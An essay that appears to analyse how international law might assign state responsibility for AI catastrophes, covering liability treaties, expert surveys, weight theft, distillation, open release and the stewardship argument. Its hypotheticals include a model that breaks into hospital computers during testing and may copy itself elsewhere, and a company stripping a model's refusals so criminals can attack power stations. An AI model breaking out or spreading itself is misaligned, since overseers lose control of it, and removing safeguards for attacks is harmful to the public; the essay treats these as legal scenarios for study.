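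The argument for extending precaution from the environment to AI is that states have also applied it to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, which implies a general principle that covers other dangerous technologies. The argument also relies on a 2011 opinion about deep-sea mining, in which an international chamber treated precaution as part of due diligence. Under that opinion, a state that sponsors a private mining company must respond to plausible signs of danger even when the science is incomplete.

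Private companies have no direct obligations under human rights law, but states must protect people's lives, including from threats that no state created. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to mudslides in Russia. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, holds that a state can violate the right to life by failing to deal with a foreseeable threat, even if nobody dies. This would allow a state to be held responsible before an AI catastrophe happens. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights holds that a state can answer for environmental harm to people abroad if the activity that caused it began on the state's territory. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* concludes that governments must license and supervise AI development, though it does not work out what rules they should adopt.

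Several of these steps are too weak to support the conclusion, and some of the contrary evidence is in the article's own footnotes. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. One legal scholar cited in the article thinks that, outside particular treaties, the principle applies only to the environment. In the Pulp Mills case the Court held that precaution does not reverse the burden of proof, so a government that challenged a frontier developer's home state would have to prove its case, even though the developer holds most of the evidence.

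Precaution might also permit regulation without requiring it. If so, Kenya could ban a foreign model without conclusive proof that it was dangerous, but could not insist that the United States or China regulate the developer. The article argues for the stronger reading, that precaution requires regulation. That reading has support from the mining opinion but is far from settled.

The human rights cases help less than they first appear to. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia to show that a threat need not be imminent, since the Human Rights Committee considered the effects of sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. But the Committee did not find that Australia had violated the right to life, partly because it still had time to act. The European Court has sometimes required a "real and immediate" risk to particular people. China has signed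 but never ratified the treaty that the Committee monitors, and the United States denies that the treaty applies outside its territory. The paper argues that the right to life binds every state anyway, as customary law. That is true of the core prohibition on arbitrary killing, but it is much less clear that custom covers uncertain technological threats to people abroad.

Critics also object that the benefits of AI are certain while the catastrophe is speculative. The article answers this well by noting that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a version of it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Still, the Rio wording calls only for cost-effective measures, which fits a duty to test and secure models far better than a duty to stop building them.

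The better-supported view is that international law requires a state hosting frontier AI developers to investigate the danger, supervise the developers with some care and warn other countries of serious risks. These duties would follow from due diligence even if precaution turned out not to be a general principle. It is probably too strong to conclude that international law already requires states to license frontier AI.

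### Treaties that deal with private danger directly

Governments can avoid most of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance who will pay, as they did for spaceflight. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, each state is responsible for its national activities in space, including private ones, and must authorise and continually supervise them. A 1972 convention made the "launching state" liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, whether or not it was careless. A launching state is one that launches an object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If several states qualify, the victim's government can claim the whole loss from any of them.

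If part of an American company's rocket, launched from Florida, fell on a farm in Kenya, the Kenyan government could claim compensation from the United States without proving that any American regulator had made a mistake. The best-known claim involved a government satellite, the Soviet Union's nuclear-powered Cosmos 954, which scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. The Soviet Union later paid 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had asked for.

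Space law comes closer than any other regime to treating a company's work as its country's. If governments applied the same rule to frontier AI, premise (3) of the argument from contribution would hold under treaty law. However, an AI system that caused a disaster might be much harder to trace to a country than a spacecraft is, because a launch is a public event with a known place and time, and investigators can often identify the wreckage.

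Nuclear treaties make the company liable first. According to Tran, American firms hesitated to build reactors in the 1950s because an accident could cost more than any of them could pay or insure. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to buy private insurance, initially for about 50 to 65 million dollars, and added a federal guarantee behind it. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 apply a similar idea across borders. Victims claim from the reactor's operator without proving fault, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. This rule, called channelling, gives victims one place to claim.

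Under the current Paris arrangements, private insurance covers at least 700 million euros, the state adds at least 500 million, and the member states together add at least 300 million. These minimums total 1.5 billion euros, which is tiny compared with the damage from an AI catastrophe. That sum would compensate for fewer than 200 deaths at the 10 million dollars per life that American regulators use.

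Tran thinks strict liability, channelling and shared funds could all be useful for AI but is cautious about copying the nuclear model. Germany and Austria contested channelling while governments were drafting the Paris Convention, and a standing objection is that it lets careless parties other than the operator escape liability. For AI, it is also unclear who the operator is. The firm that puts a model into use may be a small start-up in a poor country, unable to pay for a disaster. With public funding, taxpayers might cover the losses while companies kept the profits. Tran finds public backing easier to justify where a government is closely involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

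Finding an operator seems easier for frontier models than for AI in general. Few companies can train one, and they are large, so a treaty could channel liability to the developer. Tran's political objections are harder to answer. Until the late 1980s, victims in a country under one nuclear convention had no automatic claim if the accident happened in a country under the other. China, which has a large nuclear industry, belongs to neither. An AI treaty without the United States or China would leave out most of the danger.

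### Where experts place responsibility

A treaty that channelled liability to developers and had governments supervise them would match what many AI experts already believe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and participants rated only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

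The study's responsibility ratings, which combined obligation, capability and causal influence, were highest for general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies. Users and the public mostly scored 2 or 3 out of 5 for responsibility, but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. Companies that supply computing power or data received fairly low ratings for both responsibility and vulnerability. This is some evidence against assigning much responsibility to a country merely because it hosts a data centre, although the study put compute and data suppliers in a single category.

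For each risk, the experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years, first assuming that nobody takes extra precautions and then assuming that companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger.

| Risk | No extra precautions | Cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
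| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without extra precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and even with them, all 24 had at least a 5% chance. These figures can't be added together because the risks overlap.

The study counted a million deaths or a financial loss of 100 billion dollars as a "catastrophe", and a loss of that size need not be a global disaster. Forecasting tournaments with a much higher threshold, 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than other experts. The study's percentages are therefore a poor guide to the chance of the disasters that would matter most. The responsibility ratings do not depend on those percentages, and the experts largely agreed about who is most responsible.

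The study did not rank countries. A regulator in Washington and one in Nairobi both count as governance bodies, although only the one in Washington can inspect OpenAI. The findings support holding governments responsible for supervision, but not any particular division of responsibility between the United States and China.

### One model, three countries

Suppose a private company has its head office in country A, a research office in B and a data centre in C. Researchers in B design a training method, which the company uses to train a model in C. During a test, the model breaks into hospital computers in country D, causing losses of 50 billion euros.

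Country A requires safety tests and inspects the results, but the company hid a worrying result. As soon as A's regulator learns of the break-in, it asks C to shut down the data centre. C has no law that allows a shutdown and does nothing for two days. B knows only that the office does AI research.

If governments counted contributions by the developer's home country, they would assign the whole danger to A. Under due diligence, A might owe nothing, because it supervised the company with reasonable care and the company deceived it. C is in a much weaker position, even though it did not build the model, because it hosted a frontier data centre without giving itself the power to stop a dangerous run, and then ignored a warning.

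The table shows what D could expect from each country under different rules, assuming that all of them had joined the relevant treaty.

| Rule | A (head office) | B (research office) | C (data centre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company acted under state direction or control | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Due diligence | Probably nothing | Nothing, unless it should have known of the danger | The loss its failure caused |
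| Treaty modelled on space law | Up to the whole loss | Probably nothing | Up to the whole loss |
| Treaty modelled on the Paris arrangements | Part of a shared 0.3 billion euros | Part of the same fund | 0.5 billion euros and part of the same fund |

B is not liable under the space rule because designing a rocket does not make a country a launching state. Under the nuclear rule, the company's insurer would pay the first 0.7 billion euros, and C would pay next because the installation is on its territory. Even with every layer of compensation, D would recover only 3% of its loss.

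If A had been careless too, each country would be responsible for its own failure. Under the Commission's articles, D could not recover more than it had lost, but the articles contain no formula for dividing the compensation between A and C. The 2025 court opinion on climate change did not provide one either.

The company might respond by moving its next data centre to whichever country has the fewest rules. The chamber that gave the deep-sea mining opinion held that rich and poor sponsoring states generally have the same duties, so that companies could not choose a sponsor for its leniency. If the same rule applied to AI, C could not use poverty as a general excuse, although it might need help training inspectors.

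D would still have to show that C's two-day delay increased the damage. If the model had copied itself to computers elsewhere in the first hour, shutting down the data centre might have prevented very little of it.

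## When models are copied, released or stolen

Unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, a model can be copied by anyone who holds its weights, and they can also run it and change it. If a copy causes harm, several countries may have contributed in different ways.

Suppose a company in country A trains a frontier model that refuses to help with cyberattacks. A company in country B obtains the model, removes the refusals and puts the altered version online. Criminals in country C run it on rented chips and use it to shut down power stations in country D, costing D 10 billion dollars. In the earlier case, one company controlled its model throughout. Here the model changes hands, and nobody in A has heard of the criminals. A's responsibility depends partly on how the company in B got the model.

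### How models and the means to build them spread

B's company might have learned from research published in A how to train such a model itself. A's government could hardly have prevented this without censoring science. Companies can learn less this way than they could when Google published the transformer, because the leading American developers now publish less.

**Open-weight release.** The company in A might instead have let anyone download the weights. That would be the company's own decision, though A's government could have forbidden it or required tests, but only before the release. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The company can't recall the model or repair a safeguard in copies that other people hold.

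The danger depends on how capable the released models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that matched its score on a combined index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. On a different index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

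Other tests give longer lags. In October, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind at hacking, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the test data are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the shorter estimates probably understate the lag. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

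If A keeps its best models closed, it therefore seems to delay the spread of a given ability by three to ten months. That delay is useful but short, and the criminals in C don't need the best model in the world, just one good enough to attack a power station.

B's company might have used **distillation**, training its own model on the outputs of A's model. Developers routinely and legitimately distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a rival's model without permission is disputed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

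In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies, including the three that Anthropic had named, and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. It added that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

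These accusations call for some caution, partly because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation matters to Chinese AI as a whole. Some of the agencies' details are also puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Epoch AI dates their releases to August and September 2025. Even so, the broad claim that Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale may well be right.

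Knowing about the distillation would not make it an act of the Chinese state, since the Nicaragua judgment requires direction or control. That knowledge could help show that China failed to take care, but only if China owed other states a duty to stop its companies from distilling foreign models. Such a duty does not obviously cover breaches of a foreign company's terms of use.

A's company can look for suspicious accounts, and A's government can help companies warn one another. They can't completely prevent this kind of copying while the company sells access, because customers could use any answer to train another model. Anthropic argues that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since a developer who wants the model's abilities doesn't need to copy its refusals. But it is a prediction, and it won't hold for every model.

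**Theft.** Spies, criminals or a dishonest employee might have stolen the weights from A's company. A's government could have set security standards, inspected the company and shared intelligence about likely attackers. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of 5 on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal groups but can't reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

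Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, also reports that the reviews have added to calls for more government oversight. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the American government should take responsibility for the security of frontier developers rather than leave it to the companies as a business decision. If they are right, a theft from one of these companies would be partly the government's failure.

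**Smuggled and rented chips.** People who obtain chips gain the means to train and run a model, but not the model itself. Smugglers and their customers act illegally, while companies that rent chips abroad have often acted within the law. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is 660,000 H100 equivalents, which would be about a third of China's total compute. China would struggle to replace these chips because its leading chipmaker, Huawei, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's forecast.

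The United States has been inconsistent about stopping this. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce a worldwide licensing rule from the Biden administration. Quartz (2026) describes concerns that the decision let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's most advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, maintained in May 2026 guidance that such sales had needed a licence since before the abandoned rule (BIS, 2026). The United States also permits some sales to China. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to export certain chips there case by case rather than presuming refusal, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

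In November 2026 the United States extended its chip export controls to cover rented computing power. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for significant computing power given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already above it had 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned operations.

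The same rule abolished the Biden administration's export classification for model weights. This removes a tool for controlling transfers that a company makes willingly, but it makes little difference to theft because thieves ignore licensing requirements.

None of this would have protected D, because the criminals in C need not be a Chinese company and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. BIS (2026) justifies the rule by American national security and does not mention danger to other countries. But a government that can stop a Malaysian data centre from serving a Chinese company has some power over how those chips are used. If a model running on them endangered somebody else, that government would find it harder to claim it had no such power.

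### Four ways to divide the loss

Now suppose that A's company published its weights, and that A, B and C could each have prevented the attack by properly supervising people on their territory. The table shows what D could claim under four possible rules, in billions of dollars.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The originator answers for everything | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The last wrongdoer answers for everything | 0 | 0 | 10 |
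| Each answers in full | up to 10 | up to 10 | up to 10 |
| They divide the loss by Shapley shares | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

**The originator answers for everything.** This rule gives A a strong reason to guard its models, and frontier developers are few, rich and easy to find. But if B's spies stole the weights from A's company despite excellent security, A would be responsible for the resulting harm and B would not. The originator can also be hard to identify. The American agencies claim that Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, the rule might make the United States responsible for harm done with a model that a Chinese company released and Anthropic never wanted to exist.

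**The last wrongdoer is responsible for all the harm.** This rule fits the ordinary view that criminals are to blame for their crimes. But the criminals in C could never pay 10 billion dollars, so D would have to claim the money from C for failing to stop them. C might be a poor country that only hosted a data centre. Misuse always involves somebody other than the developer, so A would never be responsible, however recklessly its company had released the model.

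**Each country is liable for the full loss.** D could claim the whole loss from any of the three, but not more than once. The Corfu Channel case provides some precedent, since Albania had to pay although the International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines. This rule helps D, which needs only one defendant that can pay. But D would choose a country that has money and accepts the authority of a court. That country could then pay for the others mainly because it was more willing to be sued, and it might never recover anything from them.

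**They divide the loss.** This seems fairest, but somebody has to choose the shares. The attack needed all three countries' parts, so Shapley shares give each a third, even if one was far more careless than the others. If two countries had shared the work of altering the model, A's share would fall to a quarter, although A had done the same thing.

The result changes even more if the model has a substitute. Suppose a company in country E had released an equally good model, which B's company could have used but didn't. Under Shapley shares, A and E would each pay 0.83 billion dollars, and B and C would each pay 4.17 billion. A's bill falls by three-quarters because of what E's company did, and E pays for a model that played no part in the attack. This might be a reasonable way to divide the risk of an attack beforehand, since either model would have served, but it is a strange way to divide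 the cost of an attack that has happened.

Courts could instead divide the loss by fault, so that a careless country would pay more than a careful one. They would then have to decide how far A is at fault for what people in B and C chose to do.

### When somebody else acts in between

Lawyers call the later conduct in such cases an intervening act. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by another person usually breaks the causal link. If someone lends a neighbour an axe and the neighbour murders a person with it, the lender has not killed the victim. On this principle, A's part in the attack ended when B's company knowingly removed the refusals.

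But a later act does not always break the link, particularly if the earlier party was supposed to guard against it. In Home Office v Dorset Yacht (1970), seven young offenders in England escaped and damaged a yacht while their guards slept. The House of Lords held that the government could be liable even though the boys had acted deliberately, because the guards were there to control them and the damage was a likely result of letting them escape.

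Carelessness does not always make a company liable, though. In another English case, Topp v London Country Bus (1993), a company left a minibus unlocked with the key in the ignition. A thief drove it away and killed a cyclist, but the court held the company was not liable for her death.

A theft of frontier weights seems closer to the yacht case than to the minibus case. A minibus is no more dangerous than any other vehicle, while one of the main reasons to guard weights is that a thief could use them to do great harm. The security reviews also make a theft by a foreign state easy to foresee. If A's government knew of such weaknesses and did nothing, the thief's crime would be a poor excuse. Both cases concern claims in national courts, so applying them to states is an analogy, not existing international law.

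Even a careful country might have a model stolen. If no available security can stop a powerful state's hackers, country A can argue that its company did everything it reasonably could. Critics could reply that a company should not build a dangerous model until it can guard it. This reply is strong for a model that could help someone kill millions of people, but much weaker for one whose theft would mainly cost the developer money.

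A developer that releases a model chooses to give up control of it, unlike one whose model is stolen, so D would not need to prove that anyone in A was careless about security. A company that publishes weights can be almost certain that somebody will remove the safeguards, even if it doesn't know who. Not every release is wrong for that reason, since knife sellers also foresee that a few buyers will misuse kitchen knives. But A's company must justify the release by its benefits and can't claim that the alteration in B was unexpected.

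Distillation falls between release and theft. The company in A chose to sell access, but it did not agree to let a competitor copy the model's abilities. It seems fair to expect the company to make reasonable efforts to detect this copying, but not to treat it as if it had published the weights.

The Legal Priorities Project, a research organisation, recommended to the US Senate that developers be strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for malicious use of both stolen and openly released models. Strict liability would encourage developers to take every useful precaution, including ones that no regulator had thought of. But as a judgment about blame, it does not distinguish between a developer whose model was stolen despite great care and one who released it openly.

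### Khan and the centrifuge designs

The theft of European centrifuge designs in the 1970s led to a dangerous technology spreading from one country to several others. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in Amsterdam with a contractor for Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company. Urenco used centrifuges to enrich uranium, a process that can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Khan's employer had him help translate secret German documents on a newer centrifuge design. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious and warned his superiors.

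Khan left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and information about suppliers. Pakistan used them to build an enrichment plant and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using dealers in Dubai and parts from a factory in Malaysia. The Netherlands resembles A, Pakistan resembles B, and the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia resemble C. No country resembles D so far, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon built with this technology.

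It seems better to divide responsibility than to place it all on the originator or the last wrongdoer. Pakistan would bear most of the responsibility for its own nuclear programme, Khan and his customers would share it for the network's sales, and the Netherlands would be at fault for guarding the designs badly. The designs were secret because they could help make bombs, so their theft was the danger that security was supposed to prevent. Holding the originator responsible for everything would make the Netherlands and its partners answer for the nuclear programmes of four other countries, which is absurd, while holding only the last wrongdoer responsible would excuse Khan and Pakistan for everything the network sold.

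Ruud Lubbers, who was Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that it could watch him. If this is true, the Dutch government knowingly risked Khan leaving with secrets, and the United States shares responsibility for that decision. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because he had not properly received the summons.

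No country seems to have sought compensation from the Netherlands. This is weak evidence that states do not hold a country responsible for what a thief later does with technology stolen from it, because the countries most worried about Khan's network were mostly Dutch allies, and no explosion has caused losses that anyone could claim for.

Stolen weights would become dangerous much sooner than stolen centrifuge designs. Pakistan needed years to build and run its centrifuges, and it had to buy specialised parts abroad, which gave other governments chances to interfere. Someone with stolen weights and enough chips could use the model almost at once. The country the weights were stolen from would have little time to make up for bad security, so it has more reason to secure them beforehand.

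The centrifuge designs stayed useful for decades, and the first centrifuges Iran installed were descended from them. But if open-weight models remain less than a year behind the frontier, then within a year of the theft anyone will be able to download a model about as capable as the stolen one. Most of the extra danger from the theft would be over by then, unless the thief had already done something irreversible with the model. A's responsibility for later misuse would also shrink, because the thief could have obtained the same ability without A's mistake.

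### Is it wrong to release a model openly?

People who defend open release can point to the break-in at Hugging Face. Elcomsoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* reports that the company first tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, so no attack data or stolen passwords left the company, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face had good reason to want a model without strict refusals, and a rule against releasing such models would have prevented it from using one.

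Open release also gives people in poorer countries a capable model that no foreign company can switch off or make more expensive. If people in D share in these gains, their complaint about the risk is weaker. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model more closely than one they can access only through its developer. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) discusses two open letters on AI, one of which concerned the importance of open-weight models.

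Opponents reply that open-weight models are easier to manipulate and can lack oversight (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, 2026). In an experiment described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers gave GLM-5.3, a newer Z.ai model, security fixes for Firefox that were already public but had not yet reached users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned such fixes into working attacks, at about 1,000 dollars each. Criminals could do the same, and Z.ai has no way to stop them.

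The evidence from real attacks is less clear. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos from general release because it was so good at hacking. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert later argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos's weights had leaked. His reason was that GLM-5.3 had reached similar ability and had been public for over a month with little visible effect. Soon afterwards, a wave of serious vulnerabilities came to light. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely defends his argument, but he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

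One month was too short to justify much confidence. The October wave doesn't refute Lambert either, because defenders use these models too, and finding more flaws can mean they are fixing more. In any case, the experience with hacking is a poor guide to biological weapons, because a software company can send out a fix within days and nobody can do that for people's immune systems.

Whether a release is wrong depends on what it adds to the models people can already download. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, when it was only 64 days behind the closed frontier. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, scored lower, so it probably added little danger unless it has some harmful skill that Kimi lacks or reaches people who would not have used a Chinese model. The first company to release a downloadable model at a new level of ability has much more to justify, and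 at present that company is usually Chinese.

Such a company should at least test what the model can do with its safeguards removed. If the tests find a dangerous ability, the company should delay the release until defenders have time to prepare, or keep the weights closed. Its government can require this, so a careless release can become the state's failure as well as the company's. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) also considers mistakes by distributors. In the case of A, B, C and D, those mistakes would include hosting the altered model and ignoring warnings about it.

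Developers often say somebody else would have released a similar model anyway. This excuse works best for Ergo, because a better open-weight model was already available. It is weaker if two companies are about to release equally dangerous models, since each could use the other as an excuse and both would go ahead. Either company's government could offer to delay its release if the other government did the same, and a government that never tried would have a poor defence against D.

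## The claim that a leading state makes AI safer

A developer who says somebody else would have released the same model claims, at most, to have made no difference. Leading states and companies often go further and say the world is safer because they are ahead. If they are right, the country with most of the world's AI compute may have lowered the risk of catastrophe, and charging it for that risk would penalise it for making the world safer. Big emitters can't say the same of carbon dioxide, because every tonne warms the planet.

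The claim rests on what could be called the stewardship argument, since it presents the leader as looking after a dangerous technology on everyone's behalf:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI whatever we do.
2. If we hold back, somebody else will take the lead.
3. We are more careful than they are.
4. Our work therefore makes a catastrophe less likely, and we deserve credit for it, not blame.

### Who claims to be the steward

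The clearest statement comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the company Anthropic, who writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful developer could make the total risk lower than if it didn't exist. Other companies would copy its safety methods, partly because good practices attract staff. Amodei has new recruits tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

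OpenAI argued similarly in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AI affects society. It also made an unusual promise to stop competing with a careful project with good values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building human-level AI first. Anyone who seeks the lead for the sake of safety should accept a similar promise, because the argument gives no reason to prefer one careful leader over another.

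The American government talks mostly about its own security. In the opening statement of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Donald Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, likewise describes a policy of achieving supremacy in a race with China. An American lead might protect other countries too, for instance by keeping a reckless rival from developing the most advanced AI. But it could also increase the danger from AI for everyone, even if it made the United States safer from China.

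Trump has since used the US lead as a reason not to slow down. On 26 September 2026 he told reporters that the United States was "leading China by a lot" and would not slow AI down, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he said that working with Xi Jinping on governing AI would hurt American companies, KSL reported in *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. But the two leaders had just agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

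China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the American plan, and its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. That organisation now exists, and Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) that twenty-nine countries have signed its founding agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI*, calls the organisation a rival body.

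Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, described China as a "responsible major country" that supplies the world with public goods in AI. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars, and said that AI must always stay under human control and should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He presented AI as safer and fairer when many countries share it, and did not claim that the world would be safer with China in front. Still, each government's view implies that its own developers should carry on, and PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each sees the other as the problem.

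### Two alternatives that nobody can observe

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% with state A in the lead, and would have been 12% if A had held back, because a less careful rival would have led instead. (These numbers are invented.) A has then lowered the risk by two percentage points, so its marginal contribution is negative. But if A's rivals were racing only because A was, and would have slowed down if A had, the risk without A's lead might have been 7%. In that case A has raised the risk by three points, even though its companies did exactly the same things as in the first case.

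A government that isn't sure how rivals would have behaved can weight the two possibilities. If *p* is the probability that they would have slowed down, then:

expected risk without A's lead = 12% × (1 − *p*) + 7% × *p*

This equals 10% when *p* is 0.4, so A's lead reduces the risk on average if the chance that rivals would have slowed is below 40%, and increases it if the chance is higher. Somebody who puts the chance at 30% will think A deserves credit, but somebody who puts it at 50% will think A owes something, and it is hard to see what evidence would settle their disagreement.

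Nobody can observe what would have happened without A's lead. Climate scientists can't observe how hot it would be without Chevron's emissions either, but they can estimate it using well-tested physics. No comparable model predicts how China's leaders would respond to an American slowdown. The leaders may not have decided themselves, and they might have reasons to mislead anyone who asked. Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would hardly help, since the most likely result is no catastrophe whether the risk is 7%, 10% or 12%.

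Scientists on the American atomic bomb project had to make this kind of judgment during the Second World War. Many joined because they reasonably feared that Germany would build the bomb first. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States went on to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

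Hiller and Heitzig's measure assigns A some responsibility whatever A does. If its rivals would have slowed down, leading raises the lowest risk A could have achieved from 7% to 10%, so leading scores three percentage points. If they would not have, holding back raises that risk from 10% to 12%, so holding back scores two. Their ice-age example describes this awkward position.

However, besides leading as it does now or dropping out, A could lead more carefully. Imagine a passenger who takes the wheel from a drunk bus driver and then reads texts while driving. The other passengers are safer than they were, but they can still demand that the new driver put the phone away. Similarly, if A could have led and also cut the risk to 8% by testing its models for longer, it is answerable for the two percentage points between 8% and 10%, even if any other leader would have been worse. The stewardship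 argument can show at most that A was right to lead, which doesn't excuse A for skipping precautions it could have taken without losing its lead.

### Would somebody else build it anyway?

Fossil fuel producers also argue that others would supply the market if they stopped. In *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019), a company sought permission for an open-cut coal mine near the Australian town of Gloucester. It argued that refusal would not reduce emissions because steelmakers would get their coal elsewhere. Brian Preston, the chief judge of the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, rejected this argument. He found that the company had not shown that other mines would replace the coal, and that other governments might refuse permission for those mines too. He also held that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical project elsewhere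 might cause the same one.

Preston's first reason is about evidence, while the second is moral and would apply even if replacement were certain. Preston also found that the mine would spoil the landscape and harm the local community, so the judgment does not fully test either reason. Other courts have been more receptive to the defence. In 2016 an appeal court in Queensland upheld a decision that approved another coal mine, the Alpha mine, partly because power stations would otherwise burn coal from elsewhere.

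When one producer stops selling coal, economists would expect other producers to replace only part of it. The price rises a little, so other producers sell more and some buyers use less. A US appeals court relied on this reasoning in 2017, when it ruled that the government had irrationally assumed that blocking new coal leases in Wyoming would not change how much coal people burned.

If a frontier developer holds back, another developer usually produces a similar model later. The length of the delay matters because governments and researchers can use the time to prepare. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If one American company stopped, the others would therefore probably replace its work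 within months. If all of them stopped, the delay might be closer to a year, or longer if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models.

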